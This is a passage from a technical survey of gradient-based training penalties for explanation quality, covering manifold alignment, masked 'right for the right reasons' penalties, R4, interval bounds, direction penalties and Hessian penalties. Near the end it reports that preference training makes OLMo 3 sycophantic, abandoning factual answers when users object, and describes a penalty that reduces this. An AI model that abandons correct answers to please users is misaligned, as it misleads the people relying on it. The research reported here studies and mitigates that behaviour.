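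| Off-manifold sensitivity divided by on-manifold sensitivity | Off-manifold share of the squared gradient (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 5 |

At the start of the Bayes-aligned regime, the gradient is no closer to the tangent space than a random vector is. Off-manifold sensitivity must fall to about a fifth of on-manifold sensitivity before the gradient's on-manifold and off-manifold parts are equally large.

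Few papers report how much of the gradient lies along the data manifold and how much lies off it, and the clearest figures come from adversarial training. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* reports the norm of the gradient's tangential part divided by the norm of the whole gradient. On a 10-dimensional set of digit images with 1,024 pixels, this ratio averaged 0.31 for an ordinary network and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one, against about 0.1 for a random vector. Squaring these averages puts roughly 90 per cent of the squared gradient norm off the manifold for the ordinary network and 54 per cent for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network was still about nine times less sensitive in a typical direction perpendicular to the manifold than in a typical tangential one.

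If the class boundary is flat, an attack's shortest path to it follows the gradient that determines the boundary, and the shortest path within the tangent space is longer. The ratio of the first distance to the second is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the tangent space, which equals the tangential fraction of the norm. Li et al. described this in 2020 as "gradient leaking". Leaving the manifold shortens the path by 69 per cent when the fraction is 0.31 and by 32 per cent when it is 0.68.

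The fraction of the gradient that lies along the data manifold is probably smaller for larger images. When *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* enlarged the digits to 256 × 256 pixels without adding new variation, the tangential fraction fell for every explanation method it tested.

The off-manifold share of the gradient can also be small when the off-manifold gradient itself is large. If the tangential part has norm 100 and the off-manifold part has norm 10, the off-manifold share of the squared norm is 1 per cent, but a perpendicular step of length 1 still changes the output by about 10. With norms of 1 and 0.5, the share is 20 per cent, but the same step changes the output by only about 0.5. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) trains on the ratio of the gradient's norm to the norm of its projection onto a linear estimate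 of the manifold. Training can improve this ratio by making the tangential gradient steeper. That change would increase a norm penalty, so in that respect a norm penalty is safer for anyone who wants a small off-manifold gradient.

### Errors in the estimated manifold

All these numbers depend on a tangent space estimated by an autoencoder. If the autoencoder misses some real variation in the data, the measurement counts a useful tangential derivative as off-manifold. Its compression to 128 numbers probably loses fine texture, which a classifier may well use. Part of the measured fall in off-manifold sensitivity could therefore come from the penalty removing faint but real features, as the variance formula predicts.

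*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* avoided the problem on the digits by generating the images with an autoencoder's decoder, so the true tangent space was known exactly. Adversarial training improved the alignment on these images too, so a badly estimated manifold is unlikely to explain the whole effect. However, such images are much simpler than photographs. Generators of realistic images need nearly as many internal dimensions as there are pixels, so almost every vector counts as tangential.

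The two papers also disagree about whether the gradients of unregularised networks align with the data manifold better or worse than a random vector does. Srinivas and colleagues found unregularised CIFAR-10 networks more sensitive off the manifold than on it, which for small steps implies worse alignment than random. The earlier work found better alignment than random on every dataset. In the CIFAR-10 images of its user study, the average tangential fraction was 0.27, against about 0.22 for a random vector. Different network designs, a different autoencoder and steps too large for the theorem to apply could each explain the disagreement.

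Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, found support for the effect of robust training using a different kind of measurement. They attacked networks trained on MNIST, clothing images and CIFAR-10, then measured the distance between each attacked image and a generative model's reconstruction of it. Attacks on adversarially trained networks stayed closer to the estimated manifold, and training with stronger attacks brought them closer still. They suggested that ordinary training tilts the class boundary towards directions in which the data hardly vary and that robust training removes the tilt, which they observed on a two-dimensional toy dataset.

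### Work from 2026

Recent studies fit this account but measure related quantities. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) examined the input gradients of adversarially trained ImageNet networks pixel by pixel. Most entries were extremely close to zero, but very few were exactly zero.

A gradient can be small in some entries and still have a large off-manifold component. In the two-pixel example, half of the squared norm of (4, 0) is off-manifold even though one entry is zero, while (2, 2) has no zero entries and is entirely tangential.

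*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* looked away from the data, estimating the dimension of the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a given concept. The dimension was lower for more robust networks, and random images lay farther from the set when its dimension was lower. This is evidence that robust networks accept fewer meaningless inputs, but it doesn't split the gradient at real images into parts along and off the data manifold. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on the theory of Srinivas and colleagues to choose adversarially trained networks for defining distances between images. However, the direct evidence for norm penalties is still the CIFAR-10 experiment.

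### Zero as a convention

A penalty that brings the off-manifold gradient close to zero selects one of many functions that fit the data equally well. In the two-pixel example, it selects (2, 2) over (4, 0) and (0, 4) because (2, 2) has the smallest norm. A network trained this way responds equally to both pixels, and its gradient correctly reflects this. But the equal division comes from the penalty, and the data contain no evidence for it. It need not hold for a network trained without the penalty, which may respond only to the first pixel.

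Kang and colleagues call a network's response to input changes perpendicular to the data manifold "essentially undefined", because it depends on the random initialization. A penalty that replaces this response with zero removes arbitrary content from a gradient-based explanation, but it doesn't recover a correct value, because none exists.

The best possible classifier is undefined off the manifold, so it doesn't determine the gradient in directions that leave it. Srinivas and colleagues extend the classifier by blurring the data with noise, and they note that one could choose among many such distributions. The gradient depends on that choice. Suppose the data lie on the line x2 = 0. If the blur in x2 is the same for both classes, the classifier ignores x2 and its gradient in x2 is zero. With the same data, if the blur has a standard deviation of 0.1 but is centred on 0.1 for one class and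 −0.1 for the other, the gradient of the log-odds in x2 is 20.

The direction perpendicular to the data also depends on the units of the features. In the lending example, taxes were always 0.4 × income and the model's weight on income was 0.1. A very weak norm penalty, trained to convergence, keeps the decisions essentially the same but moves the weights on income and taxes to about 0.086 and 0.034. Gradient times input then attributes 86 per cent of their combined effect to income and 14 per cent to taxes. If the bank records taxes in a unit a tenth as large, so that every tax figure is ten times as big, the weights become about 0.006 and 0.024. Income's share falls to 6 per cent and taxes' share rises to 94 per cent, although the applicants and decisions are the same. The weight on gender stays at about 0.9 in both cases because gender varies independently in the data.

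People find the tangential part of an attribution easier to read. In the user study in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, participants judged it more structured than the perpendicular part in 580 of 600 comparisons and never chose the perpendicular part. But the paper notes that a random vector from the tangent space looks structured too, although it has no connection to the model.

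## Penalising reliance on features marked as irrelevant

People sometimes know which features should matter, but a norm penalty doesn't use that knowledge. A radiologist knows that a hospital's tag in the corner of a chest X-ray is not a sign of pneumonia, even if the tag predicts the diagnosis perfectly in the training set. A masked gradient penalty uses such knowledge by shrinking only the gradient entries of features that annotators marked as irrelevant.

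In the two-pixel example, a norm penalty selects the gradient (2, 2). If annotators mark the second pixel as irrelevant, a masked penalty selects (4, 0). Both gradients fit the data equally well, so the masked penalty's result is only as reliable as the annotation.

### The "right for the right reasons" objective

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the masked penalty by minimising

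−Σ_n Σ_k y_nk · log p_nk + λ₁ · Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ · Σ_i θ_i².

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, summed over the examples n and the classes k. In the second term, A_nd is 1 if annotators marked feature d as irrelevant for example n and 0 otherwise. This term is the equal-labels penalty restricted to marked features, so it too can miss reliance on those features where the model is undecided. The third term is weight decay on the weights θ_i. Training needs a second backward pass, as in double backpropagation.

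Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones. Even a relevant feature should have a small gradient far from a class boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. They also preferred a soft penalty to deleting the marked features, because annotators make mistakes.

Developers usually choose a penalty's strength by measuring accuracy on held-out data, but this fails if the held-out data contain the same misleading feature. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. In their tests, values ten times larger or smaller made little difference, but with far larger values the network did no better than guessing.

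In the toy model, penalising only b gives the objective

½(a − 1)² + (λ/2)·b²,

which has its minimum at a = 1 and b = 0 for every positive λ. The penalty on the whole output gradient also removed b, but it shrank a as well.

This case is easy because x2 carries no information. Suppose instead that x2 equals the target, while x1 equals the target plus noise of variance 0.1. The marked feature, x2, is now the better predictor, so the penalty has to outweigh that advantage. At λ = 0.1 both weights are 0.48, so the model still relies on x2 for half of its output. At λ = 10 the weights are 0.90 on x1 and 0.01 on x2.

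### Decoy MNIST

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits with a 4 × 4 pixel grey square in a random corner of each image. The square's brightness was 255 − 25 × the digit in the training images, which identifies the digit exactly, but was random in the test images.

Their small network reached 96 per cent test accuracy on ordinary MNIST. On Decoy MNIST it reached 99.6 per cent on the training images but only 55 per cent on the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant and λ₁ set to 1,000, test accuracy rose to its level on ordinary MNIST.

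They also combined measurements of flowers and of tumours into a single dataset in which either set of measurements predicted the label. Without a penalty, accuracy fell from 92 to 81 per cent when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they trained the model with a penalty for relying on those measurements, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

The penalty does not need a mask for every example. In a dataset of tiny colour images, the class could be identified by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Without annotations, the network always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 5 per cent of the images made it learn the top-row rule instead, and 50 images (0.2 per cent) were enough when every training batch included annotated ones.

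All these tests suit the penalty well, because the annotators marked the whole misleading feature and the unmarked features were sufficient for the task.

### Finding several models without annotations

If nobody knows which features are irrelevant, the same penalty can produce a series of models for an expert to choose from. Ross and colleagues call this method "find-another-explanation":

1. Train a network without a mask.
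2. For each training example, mark every feature whose gradient entry is at least 0.67 times as large as the largest entry.
3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked features.
4. Add the new network's largest entries to the mask and repeat, until accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing.

On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy on ordinary MNIST, although nobody had marked the squares as irrelevant. But in some runs, the last networks in the series started using the squares again.

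The method fails if the first network uses all the features at once. Ross gives the example of two classes that lie in opposite quadrants of a plane, so that either coordinate separates them. A network usually learns a diagonal boundary, both gradient entries are large, and the mask immediately covers everything. Ross's alternative trains the networks together and penalises the squared cosine similarity of their gradients v and w,

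(v · w)² / (‖v‖²·‖w‖²),

which is 1 for parallel gradients and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the example, this produced one horizontal and one vertical boundary.

But two networks with different gradients can make the same decisions. In the two-pixel example, the gradients (4, 0) and (0, 4) have a cosine similarity of zero, so they incur no penalty even though the two networks agree on every real image. An expert who compares the models by their gradients should therefore also check whether they disagree on real examples.

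### Reliance that moves to an unmarked copy

A model can satisfy the masked penalty and still use the information in the marked feature. Suppose the bank in the lending example also records each applicant's title, with 1 for Mr and −1 for Ms, and the annotators mark only gender. The original model has a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0 on title. Moving the 0.9 to title reduces both the penalty and gender's score in the gradient explanation to zero, but leaves every decision about a real applicant unchanged.

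An auditor who switches only an applicant's gender no longer detects the discrimination, because the new model's output does not change. To detect it, the auditor has to know about the copy of gender and switch that too. The penalty also does not affect the large opposing weights that the bank could place on income and taxes, because nobody marked those features as irrelevant.

In real data, other features often duplicate part of the information in a marked feature. Height and first name each reveal something about gender, so a model can still use them to the extent that they correlate with gender, even when gender itself is marked as irrelevant. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) cite earlier evidence that suppressing some misleading features can make a model rely more on others. They argue that the remedy is to find and mark all the misleading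 features.

Marking more features can also do harm when annotators can't tell the misleading ones from the useful ones. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) analysed linear models in which some inputs are known causes of the outcome and the rest are a mixture of unlabelled causes and shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. The penalties they studied act on the weights, which in a linear model are the input gradient. If an unlabelled cause and a shortcut are perfectly correlated, a penalty on absolute weights may keep the shortcut and drop the cause. A penalty on squared weights shrinks the causes along with the shortcuts.

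Hong and colleagues also state that the squared penalty never increases a shortcut's weight. That is true of the overall size of the penalised weights, but not of each weight. Suppose the cause and the shortcut each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the target equals the cause. Without a penalty, the model puts a weight of 1 on the cause and 0 on the shortcut. A squared penalty of strength 0.1 on both weights lowers the cause's weight to 0.725 and raises the shortcut's to 0.225.

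### Reliance hidden between the data points

Reliance can also stay on the marked feature itself. Suppose x2 is −1 for every training example of one class and 1 for every example of the other, and the network computes

g = max(0, 10·x2 + 1) − max(0, 10·x2 − 1) − 1.

In this example, a ReLU network with two hidden units outputs −1 when x2 is at most −0.1 and 1 when x2 is at least 0.1, with a slope of 10 in between. All the training points lie on the flat parts, so the masked penalty is exactly zero even though the output depends only on x2, the marked feature. Integrated gradients with a baseline of x2 = 0 would reveal this dependence. For an input with x2 = 1, the path from the baseline crosses half of the step, so x2 gets a score of 1.

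Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found the same behaviour in a trained network. On two-dimensional data with the vertical coordinate marked as irrelevant, the masked penalty made the class boundary vertical near the training points but left it curved elsewhere. Strong weight decay straightened it. They also proved that a function fitted by a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole functions, still changes with the marked feature even when its derivative with respect to that feature is zero at every training point. The lower bound on this change shrinks only if the model assumes very smooth functions, and imposing smoothness on the whole function also flattens its response to the useful features.

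### Training on changed inputs

Heo and colleagues therefore penalise wrong predictions on inputs with altered marked features. Their objective is

loss(x) + α · max loss(x + ε),

where the maximum runs over changes ε that move each marked feature by at most κ and leave the others alone. In the step example, moving x2 from 1 to −0.5 changes the output from 1 to −1, so the loss rises even though the gradient at the training point is zero. A limit of κ = 0.5 would be too small to reach the step.

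The maximum is hard to compute, so they tried three approximations. One averages the loss over random noise on the marked features. Another searches for the worst change with a multi-step attack. The third uses interval bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on the network's outputs. Their second theorem, again for Gaussian processes, bounds the remaining dependence on the marked feature. The bound is proportional to the largest distance, measured along that feature, between any input and the nearest input on which training achieved a low loss.

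Adding random noise to the marked features works poorly when many of them reveal the label, because the model can average out the noise by relying on many features at once. Suppose D marked features each equal the target, and a single unmarked feature equals the target plus noise of variance 1/K. If training adds noise of variance 1 to each marked feature, the best linear model gives the unmarked feature a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, this weight is 0.91 for one marked feature and 0.10 for 90.

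In a linear model, Bishop's equivalence makes this noise the same as a masked gradient penalty of strength 1, so a weak masked penalty has the same problem. A developer can raise the penalty's strength freely, but noise much larger than the range of pixel values makes little sense. An exact worst-case search would also avoid the problem, because moving every marked feature by κ changes a linear output by up to κ times the sum of the absolute marked weights, regardless of how many features that sum is spread across. In a nonlinear network, though, an attack may fail to find the worst case.

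Combining the two kinds of penalty helped most in the experiments. Heo and colleagues built a harder decoy dataset in which a colour that revealed the label filled half of each image. Worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, here a single digit) was 46.2 per cent with the masked penalty, 51.4 per cent with attack-based training and 95.8 per cent with both.

Gradient measurements suggest why. The masked penalty left a median gradient norm of 0.0023 on the marked half, but the gradient on the digit was only four times as large, so the penalty had nearly flattened the network's response to the digit too. Interval-based training left a norm of 6.7 on the marked half, about a twentieth of the gradient on the digit. It had preserved the network's response to the digit but hadn't fully suppressed its response to the decoy.

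None of these approximations prevents a model from using title as an unmarked copy of gender. If the model uses only title, changing gender while leaving title alone does not affect its output.

### R4: bounding the masked gradient in a neighbourhood

Ghitu and colleagues keep the gradient penalty but apply it throughout a neighbourhood of each training point. They call the method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". Its objective is

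loss(x) + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓ f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, where the maximum runs over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε.

Here m is the mask, ⊙ is entrywise multiplication, and ξ is a change of length at most ε. The mask confines this change to the marked features.

The mean value theorem shows what this achieves. Let the masked gradient have a norm of at most δ everywhere in the neighbourhood, and move x to x′ by changing only marked features. Then f(x′) − f(x) equals the gradient at some point on the line between them, multiplied by x′ − x. Only the marked entries contribute, so

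|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ · ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ·ε.

(In a ReLU network the gradient jumps, but adding up the pieces of the line gives the same bound.)

Ghitu and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to derive a looser bound, δ·ε·(1 + ε/2). In the derivation, they state that a bound on the gradient bounds the Hessian, which is not true in general. For example, the function 0.01·sin(1000·x2) has a gradient that never exceeds 10 but a second derivative that reaches 10,000. The error does not undermine the method, because the direct argument gives a tighter bound without relying on that claim.

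The neighbourhoods have to be large enough to reach the step. In the step example, the training points lie at −1 and 1, so the neighbourhoods cover the whole interval between them if ε is at least 1. Any function that rises by 2 over that interval must have a slope of at least 1 somewhere, so the penalty must be nonzero. With ε = 0.5, the step between −0.1 and 0.1 lies outside both neighbourhoods and the penalty is still zero.

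No efficient method computes the maximum exactly for large networks, so R4 comes in three versions:

- The sampled version draws several random changes to the marked features and keeps the largest value.
- The adversarial version moves the input in small steps that increase the value, and projects it back into the neighbourhood after each step.
- The certified version uses interval bound propagation to compute a number that the true maximum cannot exceed.

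Sampling and searching can both miss the maximum. In ReLU networks, the search also has no direction to follow if f is a logit, because a logit's Hessian is zero inside each linear piece, so f must be a probability or a loss.

The formulas for the three versions also differ from the objective, because they measure how much the gradient changes between the training point and the altered input, not how large it is at the altered input. In the linear toy model this change is zero for every b, so penalising it would leave b at its starting value. Adding the size of the masked gradient at the training point would fix this, because the gradient's size at the altered input can't exceed the sum of that size and the size of the change.

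### Interval bound propagation step by step

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network's calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. The step network at the training point x2 = 1, with ε = 1, shows the procedure:

1. **Input.** The marked feature can lie anywhere in [0, 2]. An unmarked feature would keep its exact value.
2. **Linear layer.** The first hidden unit computes 10·x2 + 1, which lies in [1, 21]. The second computes 10·x2 − 1, which lies in [−1, 19]. (With several inputs, the lower limit combines the lower ends of inputs with positive weights and the upper ends of inputs with negative weights.)
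3. **ReLU.** The first unit is always active, so its slope is 1. The second may be active or not, so its slope lies in [0, 1].
4. **Backward pass.** The first unit contributes 10 to the input gradient. The second contributes between −10 and 0, because its output weight is −1. The gradient therefore lies in [0, 10].
5. **Penalty.** The gradient at the training point is 0, and the end of the range farthest from it is 10. The certified penalty is computed from this 10.

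The range is exact here because the true gradient is 10 just above x2 = 0. With ε = 0.5, both units are always active and their contributions cancel, so the range is [0, 0].

With ε = 1.5, either unit may be inactive and the range becomes [−10, 10]. The true gradient is never negative, because the second unit is active only when the first one is, but the method treats the two ranges as independent. Such overestimates accumulate from layer to layer, so the bounds become nearly useless in large networks. Calculating the bounds takes at most four times the computation of an ordinary forward and backward pass.

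### Results on images and text

Ghitu and colleagues compared the methods on Decoy MNIST and two collections of real images. The ISIC collection contains photographs of skin lesions, and about half of the benign ones include a coloured patch that the annotators marked as irrelevant. The plant collection is for classifying leaves, and there the annotators marked the background. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

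| Training | Decoy MNIST, worst group | ISIC, average | ISIC, worst group | Plants, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.4 | 82.0 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Masked gradient penalty | 85.4 | 72.5 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Interval-based training and masked penalty | 88.1 | 83.3 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| R4, sampled | 88.9 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| R4, adversarial | 89.5 | 85.7 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| R4, certified | 94.7 | 85.4 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

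The masked penalty raised worst-group accuracy on ISIC by 11 percentage points but lowered average accuracy by more than 9. In Heo and colleagues' experiments on the same collection, it raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9 to 67.1 per cent but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6 to 63.2 per cent. All three versions of R4 improved both average and worst-group accuracy compared with plain training.

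Some of these differences are uncertain. On the plant images, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across runs was about 21 points for the masked penalty and 29 for sampled R4, but only 1 for certified R4.

Adversarial R4 runs on the larger networks, but certified R4 has no results for them because interval bounds are too loose. Ghitu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify film reviews, after adding "spielberg" to every positive training review and "jonah" to every negative one. They inserted one of the two words at random into the test reviews. Worst-group accuracy was 0.1 per cent with plain training, 64.7 per cent with the masked penalty and 83.0 per cent with adversarial R4.

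### How much the gradient can still change

Ghitu and colleagues also measured gradient fragility, the average width of the certified range for a feature's gradient when other values in the same region change. The table compares marked and unmarked features.

| Dataset and training | Fragility, marked | Fragility, unmarked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST, plain | 497 | 332 | 1.50 |
| Decoy MNIST, masked penalty | 4.4 | 7.7 | 0.57 |
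| Decoy MNIST, certified R4 | 0.9 | 39 | 0.02 |
| ISIC, plain | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| ISIC, masked penalty | 0.0017 | 0.002 | 0.84 |
| ISIC, certified R4 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.84 |
| Plants, plain | 4,011 | 4,410 | 0.91 |
| Plants, masked penalty | 4,520 | 4,657 | 0.97 |
| Plants, certified R4 | 89 | 98 | 0.91 |

On Decoy MNIST, certified R4 made the gradient stable on the marked features and left it free to vary on the others, as its designers intended. On the plant images, it made the gradient more stable everywhere, with the same ratio as plain training. On ISIC, it was more accurate than plain training but had higher fragility, so accuracy and stable gradients do not always go together. The masked penalty's tiny values on ISIC are consistent with its loss of accuracy, since it flattened the response to both marked and unmarked features.

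The measure favours certified R4, which trains on the same kind of interval bound. For other networks, a large value may partly reflect loose bounds rather than large changes in the gradient.

### Missing and faulty masks

Annotating every image is laborious, so Ghitu and colleagues tested the methods on Decoy MNIST with progressively fewer masks. They reduced weight decay in proportion, to isolate the effect of the masks. The masked penalty and interval-based training lost accuracy quickly as masks were removed, while certified R4, which used no weight decay, kept its accuracy until no masks were left.

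The other methods' worst-group accuracy hardly depended on the share of images with masks when they kept weight decay at its original strength, but it fell quickly when they changed the weight decay. They concluded that weight decay may account for much of the success of earlier masked methods, or at least be necessary for it. This agrees with Heo and colleagues' argument that a penalty at the training points works only if the function is smooth.

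Faulty masks did more harm than missing ones. Enlarging the masks to cover useful features hurt R4 the most, and shifting them also lowered accuracy. Shrinking them had little effect, which is somewhat surprising because all the pixels in a decoy square have the same brightness, so a network could use the unmarked pixels in place of the marked ones. The result suggests that networks do not always switch to an unmarked copy of a feature when one is available.

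### Marking directions inside the network

Annotators can mark an irrelevant feature in pixels only if it has a definite place in the image. Lighting, background scenery or the tone of a text affects many pixels or words at once. A network's internal activations may represent such a feature along a single direction, and training can then penalise the derivative in that direction.

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, do this without annotations. They train a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and encourages each number to capture a separate source of variation. They then compute the absolute correlation v_i between each number z_i and the label, and add random noise to z_i in proportion to v_i. The classifier has to give the correct answer on the noisy list and nearly the same output as on the clean one. For small noise, an expansion like Bishop's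 turns this into a penalty that contains the term

α² · Σ v_i² · ‖∂f/∂z_i‖²,

up to a weighting of the classes, plus a curvature term. Here f is the vector of logits and α sets the noise level. It is a Jacobian penalty that acts most strongly on the numbers that predict the label best.

The method assumes that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than genuine features do. If a genuine feature is the best predictor, the method penalises that feature instead. Pal and colleagues tested it on coloured digits designed to meet this assumption. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicted the label at most 75 per cent of the time, while the colour could predict it perfectly. After training on data with a perfect colour match, a plain classifier scored 0 per cent on test images with the colours reversed, and their method scored 70.3 per cent. When colour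 carried no information, their method scored about 4 points lower than plain training. Adding equal noise to all the numbers did not help.

The approach also depends on separating the features cleanly. The Waterbirds dataset consists of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the background is the shortcut. When bird type and background matched in every training image, the method raised worst-group accuracy only from 23.9 to 31.0 per cent. Pal and colleagues attribute the small gain to the difficulty of isolating a whole background in a few numbers.

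Fel and colleagues achieved much more on their own version of Waterbirds by giving the penalty the direction explicitly. They placed 64 birds on both backgrounds and took the difference between the average activations as the background direction v. For a readout s, such as a logit, computed from the activations z, their simplest penalty is

(∇s(z) · v)².

A variant multiplies the derivative by z · v, the amount of background in the activations, just as gradient times input multiplies the gradient for each input feature by that feature's value. In a pretrained image network with all its weights free to change, the penalties raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6 per cent to between 93 and 97.7 per cent, depending on the penalty. The 64 pairs had no class labels, but they provided evidence missing from the training images that bird and background can vary independently.

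The copied-feature problem reappears here because the earlier layers can start to represent the background along a direction that the penalty does not cover. Fel and colleagues therefore recomputed v during training, and updating it every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85 to 95 per cent. The choice of direction also mattered. In a network with frozen early layers, the difference of averages gave about 90 per cent, while the direction that a linear classifier used to detect the background gave about 80 per cent. The best direction for detecting a feature may differ from the one along which the activations change when the feature changes.

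A language model can also choose which directions to penalise. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. The language model rated internal features of an X-ray network by how likely they were to be misleading, without seeing any labels for drains. Plain training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3 per cent, and training on balanced data gave 56.0 per cent. Some of the penalties built from the language model's ratings matched or exceeded the balanced result. Each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points.

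Fel and colleagues applied the penalty to sycophancy, measured by how often a model abandons its answer to a factual question when the user objects. They studied the language model OLMo 3 during preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. This stage makes OLMo 3 more sycophantic, although an automated judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1 per cent of the training pairs. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs barely reduced the model's sycophancy.

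They instead penalised how much the model's preference between the two replies depended on a sycophancy direction in its activations. With the gradient-times-input version, the 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all the benchmark gains of preference training while its sycophancy stayed close to its earlier level. The method also worked on 13- and 32-billion-parameter models, with penalty strengths between 0.1 and 1. Penalties that added noise along the direction or swapped its value between examples had worked on the bird images but failed on this task. Fel and colleagues suspect those versions need some visible trace of the behaviour in the training data.

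## Penalising curvature and smoothing the activations

Penalising the size of the gradient at the training points does not stop the gradient from changing a short distance away. This allows input manipulation, in which a slight change to an input alters its explanation but not its prediction. In 2019 Dombrowski and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of ImageNet photographs until a network's explanation for one image, such as a dog, closely matched its explanation for another, such as a cat. The changes were hardly visible, and the network's outputs typically moved by about 0.001. The researchers traced the weakness to high curvature in the network's output.

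### The path-length bound

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, derived a limit on such manipulation. Let g be a class score with gradient ∇g, and move from an input x to another input x′ along some path. Over a short step dx the gradient changes by H·dx, where H is the Hessian at that point. A matrix never stretches a vector by more than its Frobenius norm ‖H‖, so the gradient changes by at most ‖H‖ times the length of the step. Adding up the steps gives

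‖∇g(x′) − ∇g(x)‖ ≤ H* · L,

where H* is the largest Hessian norm along the path and L is the path's length.

For x1·x2, moving from (2, 5) to (2.1, 5) changes the gradient from (5, 2) to (5, 2.1), a change of 0.1. The Hessian has norm √2, so the bound on this change is 0.14. For 0.01·sin(1000·x2), the second derivative reaches 10,000. A step of 0.0016 from x2 = 0 could therefore change the gradient by up to 16. It takes the gradient from 10 to about zero.

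The 2019 version of the bound followed a path along which the output stays constant, which can be much longer than the straight line between the two inputs. The 2020 version lets the output vary, so it can use the straight line. If the Hessian norm is at most H* everywhere, an attacker who moves an input by a distance r can change its gradient by at most H*·r.

### Three ways to lower the Hessian norm

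The most direct remedy adds ζ·‖H‖² to the loss at each training point, where ζ sets the strength. An exact calculation would need one backward pass per input feature, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate the norm instead:

1. Draw a random vector v with one entry per input feature, each with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Compute the gradient ∇g with a backward pass and multiply it by v, which gives the single number v · ∇g.
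3. Differentiate that number with respect to the input, using an extra backward pass. The result is Hv.
4. Use ‖Hv‖² in place of ‖H‖², and run a last backward pass to the weights.

Like the random estimate of the Jacobian norm, this estimate is right on average. For x1·x2, Hv is (v2, v1), and v1² + v2² averages 2, the squared norm of the Hessian. With one random vector per image, the measured error in the norm was about 6 per cent. This suggests that many directions contributed to the curvature, because if all of it were in a single direction, ‖Hv‖² would have a standard deviation of about 140 per cent of the true value.

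The second remedy is weight decay. For a fully connected network with L layers, whose activation function has a slope of at most S₁ and a second derivative of at most S₂, they proved that

‖H‖ ≤ S₂ · Σ S₁^(L+m−2) · (‖W_1‖ ⋯ ‖W_m‖)² · ‖W_(m+1)‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖, with m running from 1 to L.

The gradient is a product of every layer's weights and activation slopes. Differentiating it again gives one term for each layer m, from the change in that layer's slopes. The weights of layers 1 to m appear a second time in that term because they determine how fast the input to layer m's activation changes. For two layers with weight norm 2, and an activation whose first and second derivatives are bounded by S₁ = 1 and S₂ = 2.5, the bound on the network's second derivative is 2.5 × (8 + 16) = 60. Halving both norms lowers it to 5.

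The bound gives the direction of the effect but not its size. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had six layers with an average weight norm of 11. If every layer had that norm, the formula would allow a Hessian norm of about nine trillion, but the measured value was 92.

The third remedy replaces ReLU with Softplus, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βx)). Its second derivative is largest at x = 0, where it equals β/4, so a smaller β lowers S₂. The slope still rises from 0 to 1, but over a longer distance. With β = 10, it goes from 0.12 to 0.88 between x = −0.2 and x = 0.2. With β = 1, the same rise happens between x = −2 and x = 2. Smoothing therefore helps more against small changes to the input than against large ones.

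A small β does not guarantee low curvature, because the weights can offset it. A network with β = 10 computes the same function as one with β = 1 that has first-layer weights and hidden-layer biases ten times as large and last-layer weights a tenth as large. In ordinary training, however, weight norms stayed about the same as β decreased, and the Hessian norm fell.

### What changes in ReLU networks

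A Hessian penalty on a logit has no effect in a ReLU network, because the Hessian is zero within each linear piece and the gradient changes only by jumping at the borders between pieces. Pal and colleagues chose the smooth activation GELU for their classifier because ReLU would have removed the curvature term from their penalty.

Dombrowski and colleagues extended their bound to ReLU networks by counting kinks. Along a path of constant output that crosses K kinks, the squared change in the gradient is at most K·P², where P is the product of the layers' weight norms. This adds little, because the gradient is never longer than P, so its squared change can't exceed 4P² on any path. The kink-counting bound is no tighter than that when the path crosses four or more kinks. The theorem does support weight decay for ReLU networks, but only because weight decay reduces P, which limits the size of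 the whole gradient.

The loss of a ReLU network does have a nonzero Hessian, because the softmax is curved. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, penalise the largest eigenvalue of this Hessian, which is the curvature in the most curved direction. They compute it from the formula

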